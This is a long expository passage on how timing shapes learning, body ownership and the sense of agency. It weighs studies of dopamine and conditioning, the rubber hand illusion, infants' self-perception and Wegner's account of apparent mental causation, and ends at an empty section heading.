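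Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, objects that the model has to count shocks that didn't happen. Suppose about 16 shocks occur at random in an hour. If one divides the hour into two-minute trials, about 40% of them contain a shock, compared with about 0.4% if one divides it into seconds. The experiment and the rate of shocks per minute are the same either way, so Gallistel argues that animals learn rates.

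### Ratios of intervals

Gallistel and John Gibbon developed this idea into a theory of conditioning in 2000. It drew heavily on experiments with pigeons, which learn to peck at a light that signals food. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) describes two of these experiments by Gibbon and co-workers. They used 41 groups of birds, with delays of 1 to 64 seconds between light and food and gaps of 6 to 768 seconds between trials.

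T is the delay from signal to food, and C is the average time from one feeding to the next. The birds learned in fewer trials when T was shorter or C was longer, but lengthening both in proportion made no difference. Once C was more than about four times T, doubling the ratio C/T halved the number of trials needed. A 10-second light with food every 60 seconds has a ratio of 6, as does a 40-second light with food every 240 seconds, so both should take about the same number of trials. Cutting the first light to 5 seconds raises its ratio to 12, which should halve the number of trials.

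Closeness in time still matters on this account, but relative to the time between rewards. Stretching the whole schedule doesn't change how fast the bird learns per trial, much as slowing both the inputs and the leak didn't change the two-input neuron's output. But the bird's neurons don't slow down with the schedule, so a synaptic rule with a single fixed time constant can't explain the result. The brain might have traces that decay at many different speeds, or it might store the times of events and compare them later.

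Earlier experiments with rats and mice gave mixed results, so Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats, with ratios from 1.5 to 300. The ratio was a very good predictor of how many trials the rats needed to learn, and neither interval made a separate difference once the ratio was taken into account. But learning sped up less with higher ratios than the pigeon results predicted, mainly because the four groups with the highest ratios learned more slowly than expected. Harris and Gallistel think these rats did not find the first few pellets promptly. In another experiment, rats typically took 39 seconds to reach the first pellet, and a delay of that length would cut a ratio of 300 to 80. This explanation is reasonable, but they have yet to test it by training rats to find the food beforehand.

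The ratio determined how soon a rat showed that it had learned, but the delay itself affected how vigorously the rat eventually responded. Shorter delays led to more frequent visits to the food tray.

Gallistel concludes that events can become associated however far apart they are, and that there are no decaying eligibility traces. In one of his examples, an animal spends six hours in a chamber, hears a noise and gets a shock one second later. The six hours are 21,600 times as long as the one-second delay, and at that ratio one experience should be enough to learn from. But the average delay in Harris and Gallistel's groups of rats was only 6 to 62 seconds, and the average time between rewards was at most 70 minutes. These results rule out a fixed limit of a few seconds on this kind of learning, but there could still be a longer one. They are also no reason to deny the traces that experimenters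 have found at synapses.

### Looking back from a reward

The neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri and co-workers have proposed a different account, in which an animal looks back when it gets a reward and learns what came before. Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times an hour and a reward follows 10 of those tones, with no other rewards. Looking forward, a tone leads to a reward 10% of the time. Looking back, a tone came before every reward. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

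chance of reward after a tone = chance that a tone came before a reward × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of tones).

Here, this is 100% × 10/100, or 10%. The animal can therefore learn the backward relation at each reward and use it to work out the forward one.

The standard theory is temporal difference learning, which extends Rescorla and Wagner's idea to every moment. The brain continually estimates how much reward is coming, and dopamine signals the error in that estimate. The error is the reward just received plus the change in expected future reward. If a mouse receives no reward but its expected future reward rises from 2 units to 5, the error is 3.

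*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) compared the theories in eleven tests on mice. In one, untrained mice received drops of sugar solution at random, about every 12 seconds. Prediction error should have fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew in every animal. In another, the team lengthened the delay between a sound and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. On the standard theory, this should have reduced the dopamine response to the sound. The mice soon licked later, but that response did not change significantly.

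The backward-looking theory also predicts that each reward should produce more learning when rewards are rare, because the brain updates the backward relation only when a reward arrives. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They played mice a quarter-second tone, gave them sugar solution about a second later, and varied the time between trials from group to group.

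| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, mice given ten times as many trials learned no sooner. The proportional rule failed when trials were an hour apart, where it predicted that mice would learn in 1.3 trials. Giving mice only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, did not speed up their learning, so the number of trials per day can't explain the effect. Spacing also changes the shape of the dopamine signal. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran along a virtual corridor to a reward, and their dopamine rose gradually on the way only when the pauses between runs were short.

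Gallistel's ratio explains the results in the table equally well, because the delay between tone and reward was the same in every group. Burke and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other by playing tones 60 seconds apart and rewarding only half of them. This doubled the time between rewards, but it also doubled the amount of tone per reward, so the ratio stayed the same. The mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close to the roughly 44 expected if the time between rewards matters and well below the roughly 91 expected if the ratio matters. However, *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* reports that doubling the time between pellets did not change how many pellets rats needed, as long as the signal was equally informative. The experiments used different species and different intervals, and neither result is enough to reject the account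 it contradicts.

Prediction-error theorists have replied. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* argues that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of temporal difference learning. It also describes an experiment in which mice moving through a virtual world were suddenly moved nearer to a reward or further from it. Their dopamine briefly rose or fell, as it should if it tracks changes in expected reward. According to the article, the rival model did not reproduce this result.

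In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that water followed a certain odour 75% of the time, then gave them extra water at other times. In one group, the extra water came without warning, and the mice licked less in response to the first odour and their dopamine response shrank. In another group, a different odour came before the extra water, and licking hardly changed. The first odour preceded the same proportion of rewards in both groups, so that proportion can't explain the difference. Temporal difference learning can explain it, if the model includes what the animal expects between trials.

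Namboodiri's group has since found an effect that is hard to explain with rival theories. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones each led to a reward half the time, then stopped rewarding tone A until the mice no longer responded to it. When the rewards returned, these mice relearned within a few trials, so they had kept some memory of the pairing. Other mice received rewards after tone B while tone A went unrewarded. They relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Relearning was also slow when the rewards after tone B came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A.

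This doesn't directly contradict Qian and colleagues, who measured responses to a signal that still predicted reward, not the speed of relearning. But it shows that an event can affect what an animal learned days earlier about another event.

The dispute extends to neural circuits. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that stimulating certain neurons in the mouse striatum triggered a burst of activity in dopamine neurons and, after a short delay, inhibited them. The delay lets the circuit subtract what has just happened from what is happening now, which is roughly the calculation that temporal difference learning needs. Namboodiri replied that this does not rule out the backward-looking theory, which also involves comparing successive states. Whichever theory is right, timing has a causal role in learning, but the theories differ on which intervals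 matter and how the brain uses them.

### Which views belong to one object

Closeness in time matters for perception too, even without rewards. A cup casts a different image on the eye whenever the viewer moves, yet we recognise it as the same cup. The visual system could learn to do this by linking images that occur close together in time, since these usually come from the same object.

Nuo Li and James DiCarlo tested the idea in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex* (2008). They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area that responds to whole objects. Many of these neurons respond more strongly to one object than to another, wherever the objects appear. When an object (P) appeared at a chosen position away from the centre of gaze, the monkey moved its eyes towards it, and the experimenters replaced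 it with a different object (N) during the eye movement. The monkey therefore saw P to one side and, a moment later, N in the centre.

After an hour or two, neurons that had preferred P to N began to lose that preference at the chosen position, and some started to reverse it. This didn't happen at a control position where the objects stayed the same. The neurons were starting to respond to P at one position and N at the other as if they were views of a single object. David Cox, DiCarlo and colleagues had already found in *'Breaking' position-invariant object recognition* (2005) that similar swaps made people confuse objects across positions.

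Binding by synchrony was a proposal about how the brain groups features at the moment of seeing. In learning, by contrast, experiencing events close together in time changes how neurons respond later. That change can appear in the response to a single image, and the neurons for the image's different parts don't have to repeat the timing that occurred during learning.

### Does learning across a gap require awareness?

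In delay conditioning, the signal continues until the outcome arrives, while in trace conditioning it stops earlier, leaving a gap. Robert Clark and Larry Squire argued in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (1998) that only trace conditioning requires awareness.

Participants watched a silent film while hearing two sounds, one of which preceded a puff of air to the eye. They counted as having learned if they blinked more at that sound than at the other. A questionnaire afterwards tested whether they had noticed how the sounds and puffs were related. When there was no gap between the sound and the puff, people learned whether or not they had noticed. With a gap of 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, only those who had noticed learned. Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus could learn without the gap but not with it.

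People might have learned because they noticed the relation, or they might have noticed it because they were already blinking at the right sound. Clark and Squire later found that explaining the relation in advance helped people learn in trace conditioning, while a demanding second task prevented learning. This suggests that awareness came before learning, although the second task could also have disrupted memory for the sound during the gap.

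Delay conditioning, which has no gap between the signal and the air puff, may also require awareness. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, gave people tasks that made them attend to the stimuli without revealing that one signalled the air puff. People who didn't notice the relation didn't learn to blink in response to the signal, and telling people about the relation greatly increased learning. If so, the need for awareness may have more to do with how people learn such relations than with holding a signal in mind.

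In *Classical conditioning in the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (2009), Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues used trace conditioning to test patients in these two states. They report that some patients learned to tense the muscles around the eye after a tone that came before an air puff, and tensed them more as the puff approached. Healthy people under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn. Patients who learned more were more likely to recover later. The researchers concluded that some patients might have partly preserved conscious processing that they could not report.

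That conclusion depends on trace conditioning requiring awareness in these patients. Partial consciousness could explain the link with recovery, but so could less brain damage. The comparison with anaesthesia has a similar weakness, because propofol removes awareness but could also prevent learning directly.

Learning to link events across a gap in time doesn't require knowledge that people can later report. In *Humans can learn new information during sleep* (2012), Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping people and, after a gap, presented pleasant or unpleasant smells. The sleepers began to sniff more deeply at tones that had preceded pleasant smells than at those that had preceded unpleasant ones, even when no smell followed. They still did so after waking, but didn't remember learning it. They might have briefly experienced the tones and then forgotten them, so the result doesn't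 prove that they learned without any experience.

Fruit flies can also learn to link events separated by a gap. Galili, Lüdke and colleagues (2011), in *Olfactory trace conditioning in Drosophila*, found that flies learned to avoid an odour that ended a few seconds before an electric shock. They needed more training than when the two overlapped, but eventually learned equally well. The flies' smell receptors stayed active for a few seconds after the odour had gone, in a pattern specific to that odour. This activity did not closely match which odours the flies confused, so the trace of the odour they used for learning may lie deeper in the brain.

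Trace conditioning in flies could mean that flies are conscious or that trace conditioning doesn't require consciousness, and the experiment doesn't show which. Treating it as a sign of consciousness would require independent evidence that it depends on experience and not just on some activity that outlasts the signal. Even isolated tissue, which few people think has experiences, can learn intervals. In the interview *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the neuroscientist discusses slices of cortex that learned, in a dish, to predict when a pulse of light would come.

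### Past timing and present timing

Jura (2020), in *Synaptic clock as a neural substrate of consciousness*, ties consciousness to learning much more closely, suggesting that what we experience corresponds to temporary changes at synapses, not to spikes. A spike ends once it has carried its signal, whereas a synaptic trace is a change that lasts for a while. Jura thinks this fits experience, which changes constantly although each of its contents must last for some time. On this view, events become associated in memory only if they occur within the same subjective moment, and the length of that moment differs between kinds of content.

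In Jura's proposal, present timing is part of what makes up an experience, because the experience would last as long as the synaptic change behind it. The resemblance between traces and experience is weak evidence for this, since other brain processes, including patterns of repeated firing, also persist while changing. A better test would be to stop synapses from changing for a few seconds without affecting which neurons fire. If Jura is right, the person's experience should change at once. If synaptic change only stores information for later, the experience should stay the same, but the person should fail to learn from it. No one has separated synaptic change from firing this cleanly in a person.

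In the other findings about learning, past timing helped to produce a circuit. The spacing of rewards shaped what Burke and colleagues' mice expected, the swapped objects changed what monkeys' neurons responded to, and brains learn the usual delay between an action and the touch that follows. Once a circuit has formed, its responses depend on its present connections. It doesn't follow that its neurons must fire at particular moments for their activity to be conscious.

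Suppose an exact copy of one of Li and DiCarlo's monkeys were assembled in an instant, with the same synapses and activity. Its neurons would respond to P and N just as the original's do, even though it had never seen an object change during an eye movement. Functionalists would normally say that the two monkeys have the same experience, because their brains are organised in the same way. The timing of past events would then matter only as a cause of the circuit, and the same circuit could have been produced without it.

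Some philosophers would disagree about the copy. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argued that what a state represents depends partly on its history, such as what evolution or learning selected it to do. On this view, the copy's neurons may not represent objects when it first comes into existence. If experience also depends on what neural activity represents, past timing could help constitute an experience by giving the activity its content. Showing that present timing matters would still take a separate argument, because two brains with the same history and connections could run at different speeds.

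## Does telling self from world depend on handling delays?

When an image slides across an animal's eye, either something in the world has moved or the eye has. The animal needs some form of the self-other distinction to tell which. Fesce traces that distinction to a timing problem: the brain receives signals from the world late and has to send commands to the muscles early.

### Late senses and early commands

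Fesce's main example is a lizard catching a fly that moves at 2 metres per second. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the lizard would miss by 2 centimetres if it aimed at where it saw the fly. Human nerves are longer, and their delays add up to several tens of milliseconds. If a visual signal takes 30 milliseconds to reach the cortex and a command takes another 30 to move the hand, the fly travels 12 centimetres in that time, so a person must aim that far ahead of where they see it.

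From such cases, Fesce argues roughly as follows:

1. The senses describe the recent past, so the brain has to extrapolate to estimate where things are now.
2. Muscles respond late, so the brain has to work backwards from the movement it needs to the commands it must send in advance.
3. New commands change the animal's own movement, but a new estimate of the fly's path does not change the fly's path.
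4. An animal that acts successfully in real time must therefore handle the two differently. Fesce calls this difference "identity".
5. Commands produce sensations after a delay, and the animal learns from success and failure which commands have which results. Fesce calls this causal link "agency".

None of these steps is described in terms of experience. Fesce thinks that even a bee's brain must distinguish self from world, whether or not the bee is aware of anything, and that in more complex brains this distinction may develop into a conscious sense of self.

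Brains seem to predict upcoming sensory input. Fesce cites recordings from part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The output closely matched the input that arrived 20 milliseconds later, and matched reasonably well for input up to 100 milliseconds later. Reptiles catch insects with only a rudimentary version of this part of the cerebellum, so other circuits must be able to handle delays too.

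Fesce also discusses neurons that respond only to inputs arriving together, but treats synchrony only as the way a neuron detects a pattern, and does not claim that simultaneous firing is enough for consciousness. Fesce does suggest that narrow time windows help information spread through the brain and so become conscious. Timing would then help cause consciousness without being part of what consciousness is. A functionalist can accept the whole argument, because it concerns what a system has to compute when its signals are late.

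The argument doesn't depend on absolute speed either, because the problem would be the same if a lizard and a fly both slowed down by the same factor. Fesce similarly argues that bee colonies and anthills, which react slowly as wholes, don't need to distinguish self from world because they rarely have to respond to anything fast.

### Is it the delay or the control?

Fesce's own thought experiment suggests that control matters more than delay. In it, a program runs a tennis machine that serves balls and must also catch the ones the player hits back. One part of the program tracks the ball and another moves the machine. The processor is fast enough to track the ball with practically no delay, but the machine is heavy and has to set off early. Both parts will make errors. If the predicted path of the ball is wrong, the program only has to revise its prediction, but if the machine is off course,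 the program has to move it. Fesce concludes that the program must distinguish what it controls from what it doesn't, and that this doesn't require awareness.

This example has no sensory delay, but the distinction remains. The machine's weight arguably still forces it to act early, so a clearer case is a program that moves a dot on a screen to intercept another dot, with no delay at all. Only one of the dots responds to the program's commands, so it still can't treat them alike. Conversely, a forecasting program that estimates a storm's present position from ten-minute-old images has to deal with a delay, but it controls nothing and doesn't need to distinguish self from other. Delay therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the distinction.

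Delays do make it more important to keep track of one's own actions. If a shower takes ten seconds to respond to the tap, someone who reacts only to the present temperature will keep turning the tap and get scalded. They need to remember the turns they have already made. The program with the dots could succeed without such a record by always closing the gap. This makes a weaker version of Fesce's hypothesis plausible, in which delays forced nervous systems to represent the difference between self and world in more detail but did not create it.

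The relevant delay is the one for the whole loop from sensing to movement, and a fast processor shortens only part of it. This also affects Fesce's claim that electronic systems almost never need the distinction between self and world, because they can sense and react in less than a millisecond. The tennis machine has a fast processor and still needs the distinction. In another version of the thought experiment, the machine has to intercept an asteroid 3,000 kilometres away. Light takes 10 milliseconds to cover that distance, and an asteroid moving at 20 kilometres per second would travel 200 metres in that time. "Almost never" allows for exceptions, but they would include any robot with a heavy arm or a distant sensor.

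Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, start instead from the effects of action. They propose that much early sensing was reafferent, meaning it responded to the effects of the animal's own actions. Swimming, for example, changes the flow of water over the body, and even an animal fixed to one spot may create a current to feed itself. Such an animal may need to tell its own current from the sea's, and would face this problem even if its signals arrived instantly. One solution is a corollary discharge, a pathway that lets the animal track its own actions. Similar pathways appear in explanations of why people feel in control of what they do.

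*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* argues that an animal feels a sensation only if its nervous system can combine the sensory signal with a copy of the motor command. Fesce's hypothesis does not need this further claim, since it places the self-other distinction before any awareness.

### Moving sight and touch apart

People process signals from their bodies differently, and they also feel that their bodies are their own. Psychologists call this body ownership and often study it with the rubber hand illusion. The participant looks at a rubber hand while their real hand lies hidden nearby, and an experimenter strokes both. If the strokes are synchronized, most people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

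Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki (2009) tested the illusion on 18 students in *Rubber Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*. They stroked each student's hand and a rubber hand at the same time, but showed the rubber hand on a video that lagged by 100 to 600 milliseconds. The illusion was strong at delays of up to 300 milliseconds, weaker at 400 and 500, and no longer significant at 600.

These figures come from one questionnaire item. Participants' agreement with the direct statement that the rubber hand felt like their own did not change significantly with delay. The researchers had also excluded six drowsy participants who showed little illusion. Another common measure is how far the felt position of the real hand shifts towards the rubber one, and this did not differ significantly between delays either. That shift may not measure ownership, though. *Predictability of Delayed Visual Feedback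 Under Rubber Hand Illusion Modulates Localization* (Shibuya, Unenaka and Ohki, 2021) found that it could occur without the illusion.

In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* (Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues, 2022), participants said after each series of taps whether the rubber hand had felt like their own. The researchers varied the interval between the seen and felt taps, and used augmented reality glasses to add visual noise. The table shows how often participants said yes.

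| Visual noise | Taps together | Rubber hand tapped 500 ms earlier | Rubber hand tapped 500 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 13% | 10% |
| 30% | 96% | 21% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 26% | 29% |

People were more tolerant of a mismatch when they couldn't see clearly. Chancel and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain estimates whether the sight and the touch have a common cause. By Bayes' rule,

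odds of a common cause after the taps = odds before the taps × (probability of the measured interval with a common cause ÷ its probability with separate causes).

In their model, participants began with an average 80% probability of a common cause, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a measured interval of 300 milliseconds is six times as likely if the causes are separate. The odds fall to 4 to 6, a probability of 40%, so the person says no. Noise makes the measurement less reliable, so the same interval might be only one and a half times as likely if the causes are separate. The odds are then 4 to 1.5, or 73%, and the person says yes. This model fitted the answers better than one with a fixed cut-off regardless of noise.

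On this account, timing is one kind of evidence, and other kinds can replace it. Samad, Chung and Shams (2015) predicted in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference* that a rubber hand in a plausible position near the real one could produce the illusion without any touch. In their first experiment, 73% of participants rated the rubber hand as their own before anyone had stroked it. Some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but a second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. People's skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more when scissors threatened a plausibly placed rubber hand than when they threatened one hanging out of reach or an empty space. Synchronous stroking strengthened the illusion but wasn't necessary for it.

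### Changing the brain's own rhythm

The experiments described so far changed the timing of the stimuli. D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (2026), in *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration*, also changed the timing of brain activity. Alpha waves are brain rhythms of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second. Among 46 people, those with slower alpha waves over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, accepted the rubber hand as their own at longer delays.

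To test whether the rhythm caused the difference, the researchers passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of 30 people. They measured the window for ownership as the spread of a bell curve fitted to the "yes" answers. It averaged 165 milliseconds with sham stimulation, 208 at 8 hertz and 138 at 13 hertz. The window for judging whether sight and touch were simultaneous also widened at 8 hertz and narrowed at 13.

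D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that when alpha waves are slower, the brain samples the signals less often and so is less certain about the time between signals. Their analysis favoured this explanation over a change in people's prior expectation that the signals share a cause. An earlier study found no link between alpha frequency and the ability to separate stimuli in time, so the general theory remains disputed.

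This is better evidence that neural timing affects body ownership than delaying a video can provide. It doesn't show that the timing is part of what body ownership is, because the stimulation also changed what people could detect.

### Owning a hand without moving it

In these experiments the participant's hand stayed still, so there was no motor command to send early, yet people came to treat the rubber hand as part of themselves. At least in adults, then, the brain can assign an object to the body without comparing late perception with early action. Fesce partly anticipates this, noting that touching one's own body produces sensations that touching other objects does not, but considers the difference in timing a much stronger reason for the distinction between self and world. But the adults had spent years moving their hands, so the illusion can't show that this distinction would have developed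 without action.

Tsakiris, Longo and Haggard (2010), in *Having a body versus moving your body*, separated body ownership from agency. People watched a video of their own finger moving, either almost live or half a second late, while they moved it themselves or an experimenter lifted it with a thread. In brain scans of 19 people, the near-live video was associated with activity in regions along the brain's midline when the experimenter lifted the finger, and in a region involved in preparing actions when people moved it themselves. The researchers found no shared activity specific to both conditions.

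If ownership and agency rely on separate mechanisms, Fesce's single contrast between perception and action is unlikely to explain both feelings. But scans of 19 people could easily miss a shared mechanism, and the two feelings often change together. In *‘Robot’ Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, Ismail and Shimada (2016) found that participants who moved a virtual hand felt both more strongly when the visual feedback was delayed by less than 190 milliseconds than when the delay was longer.

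### Infants watching their own legs

Studying infants can show how the distinction develops. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) showed five-month-olds live video of their own legs on one screen and a recording of another infant's legs on a second. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other infant's legs. The figure was 66% when a tray and bib hid their own legs from direct view, so they must have been comparing the video with how their movements felt.

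Bahrick and Watson suggested that a perfect match between felt and seen movement might identify the self, while an imperfect match identifies something else. Delay plays no special part in this account. One of the two videos showed another infant making different movements, so the videos differed in content as well as timing.

*Discrimination Between Real-Time and Delayed Visual Feedback of Self-Performed Leg Movements* describes a cleaner test of timing. Infants saw their own legs on two screens, and after a minute one video switched to a 3-second delay. Three-month-olds looked equally at both videos, six-month-olds tended to look longer at the delayed one, and only nine-month-olds clearly preferred it.

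Later results were less consistent. In *Infants’ preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, Zmyj reports that one group of six-month-olds showed no preference. Another group preferred the delayed video in two sessions, but the infants who preferred it most in one session were not reliably those who preferred it most in the other. Zmyj therefore warns against treating the preference as a measure of an infant's stable sense of agency.

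Even newborns may notice delays between sight and touch. According to *Body Perception in Newborns*, they can tell synchronous stimulation from stimulation 5 seconds out of sync when what they see relates to their own bodies. What infants see matters at older ages too. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which 10-month-olds distinguished matching from non-matching sight and touch when they watched a doll's legs, but showed no preference when they watched wooden blocks.

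Infants who look longer at one video can tell the two apart, but they may not recognise either as themselves. These experiments also don't test Fesce's mechanism closely. A delay of 3 seconds is about a hundred times longer than the delays a nervous system has to compensate for when catching a fly, so an infant could notice it just by comparing a kick with the picture, without predicting anything.

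### Contingency with a delay

The delayed videos raise a problem for an account based only on contingency. When a video lags by a constant 3 seconds, every kick still produces a matching kick on the screen, so an infant with a perfect memory could work out that the legs were its own. Likewise, if a rubber hand is always stroked half a second after the real hand, every stroke still has a match. Samad and colleagues think this may be why their asynchronous stroking did not fully eliminate the illusion. But the illusion is usually much weaker at such delays, so temporal contiguity matters as well as contingency.

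The common-cause account can explain why. People usually see and feel a touch on their hand at nearly the same time, so a long gap suggests that the sight and the feeling have different sources. A gap also makes it harder to match each sensation to a movement, especially when an infant kicks several times in 3 seconds. Neither explanation requires the brain to build its idea of the self from its own delays.

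Simulated animals could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could train some with delayed senses and muscles to catch prey, and others with no delays, then look for internal signals that track the animal's own movements separately from the prey's. If both groups developed such signals, control without delays would be enough to produce the distinction. If only the delayed group did, this would support the weaker version of Fesce's hypothesis, that delays force an animal to keep a record of its own actions.

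## How does timing shape the feeling of being in control of an action?

Many pedestrian crossings have a button that does nothing at busy times, because a timer controls the lights. Someone who presses it just before the lights change can feel in control of them without being in control. The reverse can happen on a slow computer, when someone clicks on a file and doesn't realise that the click opened a window ten seconds later. A person is in control if their intention guides an action and the action produces its effect, whether or not they have a sense of agency. Experimenters can weaken the sense of agency by delaying an effect by a fraction of a second, even though the person still causes it.

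### Comparing predictions with feedback

According to the comparator model, the feeling of control comes from a process the brain uses to control movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to circuits that predict how the movement will feel, look and sound, called a forward model. The brain then compares the prediction with the feedback from the senses. If they match, the feedback seems self-produced and the person feels in control. If they differ, for example because the feedback is late, the feedback seems to have some other cause.

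In the model, the brain predicts a self-produced touch and weakens the sensation, which would explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) tested this in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*. Participants moved a robot arm with their left hand, and a second robot copied the movement to touch their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, intense and pleasant than the same touch when they weren't producing it.

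The researchers then made the second robot lag behind the first by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, as Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith explain in *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation*. The longer the delay, the more the touch tickled. Changing the direction of the touch relative to the hand movement had a similar effect, so the prediction seems to cover both when and where a touch will occur. Participants still caused every touch, so the delay changed how the touch felt but not their control over whether it happened.

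### Learning a new delay

These results don't show whether a delayed touch tickles because it comes long after the movement or because it comes later than the brain expected. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019) separated the two explanations in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*. Thirty people tapped a sensor with their right index finger, and a device tapped their left index finger either at once or 100 milliseconds later. After 500 taps with the same delay, the participants compared the strength of test taps with that of other taps. The table shows how much weaker a 2-newton tap felt than it did when they kept their right hand still.

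| Delay during training | Immediate tap felt weaker by | Tap 100 ms late felt weaker by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 newtons | About 0 |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.06 newtons | 0.08 newtons |

After training with the delay, a late tap felt weaker than it had before, and an immediate tap felt stronger. The participants' expectations had changed. Closeness in time can't explain the difference, because the test taps had the same timing before and after training. But 500 taps did not fully reverse the original pattern, since the immediate and late taps ended up about equally weakened.

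The effect of training grew with the number of taps, as expected if the brain gradually corrects its prediction. A late tap felt weaker after only 50 training taps, while the change for an immediate tap took 200 to become clear. Training also affected tickling in another group of 30 people. Before training, they judged a touch 150 milliseconds late to be more ticklish than an immediate one 73% of the time on average. After they got used to the delay, this fell to 65%, a small drop that was only just statistically significant.

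Adapting to a delay can make an effect seem to come before its cause. In *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation*, Stetson, Cui and colleagues (2006) asked 25 people to press a key and say whether a flash came before or after the press. The flash usually came 35 milliseconds after the press in one block of trials, the shortest delay their equipment allowed, and 135 milliseconds after it in another. On the remaining trials in each block, the flash came at an unexpected time.

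The interval at which the press and flash seemed simultaneous was 44 milliseconds longer in the second block. A flash about 40 milliseconds after the press therefore usually seemed to follow it in the first block and precede it in the second. Most flashes in the second block clearly came after the press, so participants might have said "before" more often to balance their answers. To check, the researchers ran a version in which they asked only about flashes spread evenly before and after the press, and the shift was almost the same.

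When the key moved up to tap a passive finger, the shift was only 16 milliseconds and not quite significant. Acting therefore seems to strengthen the adaptation. The shifts were also smaller and not significant with added delays of 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, perhaps because people no longer thought their press caused the flash.

Stetson and colleagues did not ask people how much control they felt over the flash. But people are unlikely to feel that they caused something that seemed to happen before they acted. If so, bringing an effect closer to an action can weaken the feeling of control if the person has learned to expect a delay. The comparator model predicts this, because in that model the feeling of control depends on whether feedback arrives when the brain expects it.

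### A thought at the right moment

The psychologist Daniel Wegner explained the feeling of control differently. Wegner and Wheatley proposed in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret a thought as its cause. They named three conditions:

- **Priority:** the thought comes before the action, at a suitable interval.
- **Consistency:** the thought fits what then happens.
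- **Exclusivity:** the person notices no other likely cause.

Wegner and Wheatley give the example of someone who looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then sees it move. If this kept happening, the person would start to feel that they were moving the branch. The feeling would not arise if the thought came after the movement, if something else moved, or if a lumberjack was shaking the tree. Wegner and Wheatley think we come to feel that we move our own limbs in much the same way. Unconscious processes might produce both the thought and the action, so a person could feel that the thought caused the action when it didn't.

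They admit that little is known about how long before an action the thought should come. They suggest that it should usually come within about three seconds, because attention tends to wander after that, or within about 30 seconds if it only has to remain in short-term memory. Someone who planned an action last week but doesn't think of it just beforehand may have little sense of willing it.

They tested priority with an experiment called I Spy, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*. A participant and an experimenters' assistant posing as another participant together moved a small board mounted on a computer mouse. The pointer passed over pictures of objects, and every 30 seconds or so the pair had to stop it on one. On some trials, the assistant secretly forced the stop, and the participant heard the object's name at a chosen time. Participants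 said they had intended the stop more when they heard the name 1 or 5 seconds before it than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

The experiment shows that a well-timed thought can make people feel more strongly that they intended something another person caused. But the participants also had their fingers on the board, so they were partly right to think they were involved. The result also doesn't show that intentions never cause actions, just as misjudging what caused a noise doesn't show that noises have no causes.

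In other cases, the feeling of control differs more sharply from actual control. Wegner and Wheatley describe a patient whose left hand grabbed nearby objects and picked at her clothes. She accepted that the hand was hers but felt no control over it, so she had a sense of body ownership without a sense of agency. They also cite an experiment in which magnetic brain stimulation influenced which index finger participants moved, although participants still felt they were choosing freely.

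The comparator model relies on predictions that the motor system makes before feedback arrives, while Wegner's account relies on a judgement about causes, which people can make afterwards. Haggard (2005) argues in *Conscious intention and motor cognition* that the sense of agency results from predictive motor control and not merely from such judgements. Prediction and judgement could also work together. Participants in I Spy had little reason to predict exactly when the assistant would stop, so motor predictions left room for a thought to influence what they believed. When someone moves their own hand and sees it move at once, the prediction may be enough to produce a sense of agency without reflection.

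### Actions that seem closer to their effects

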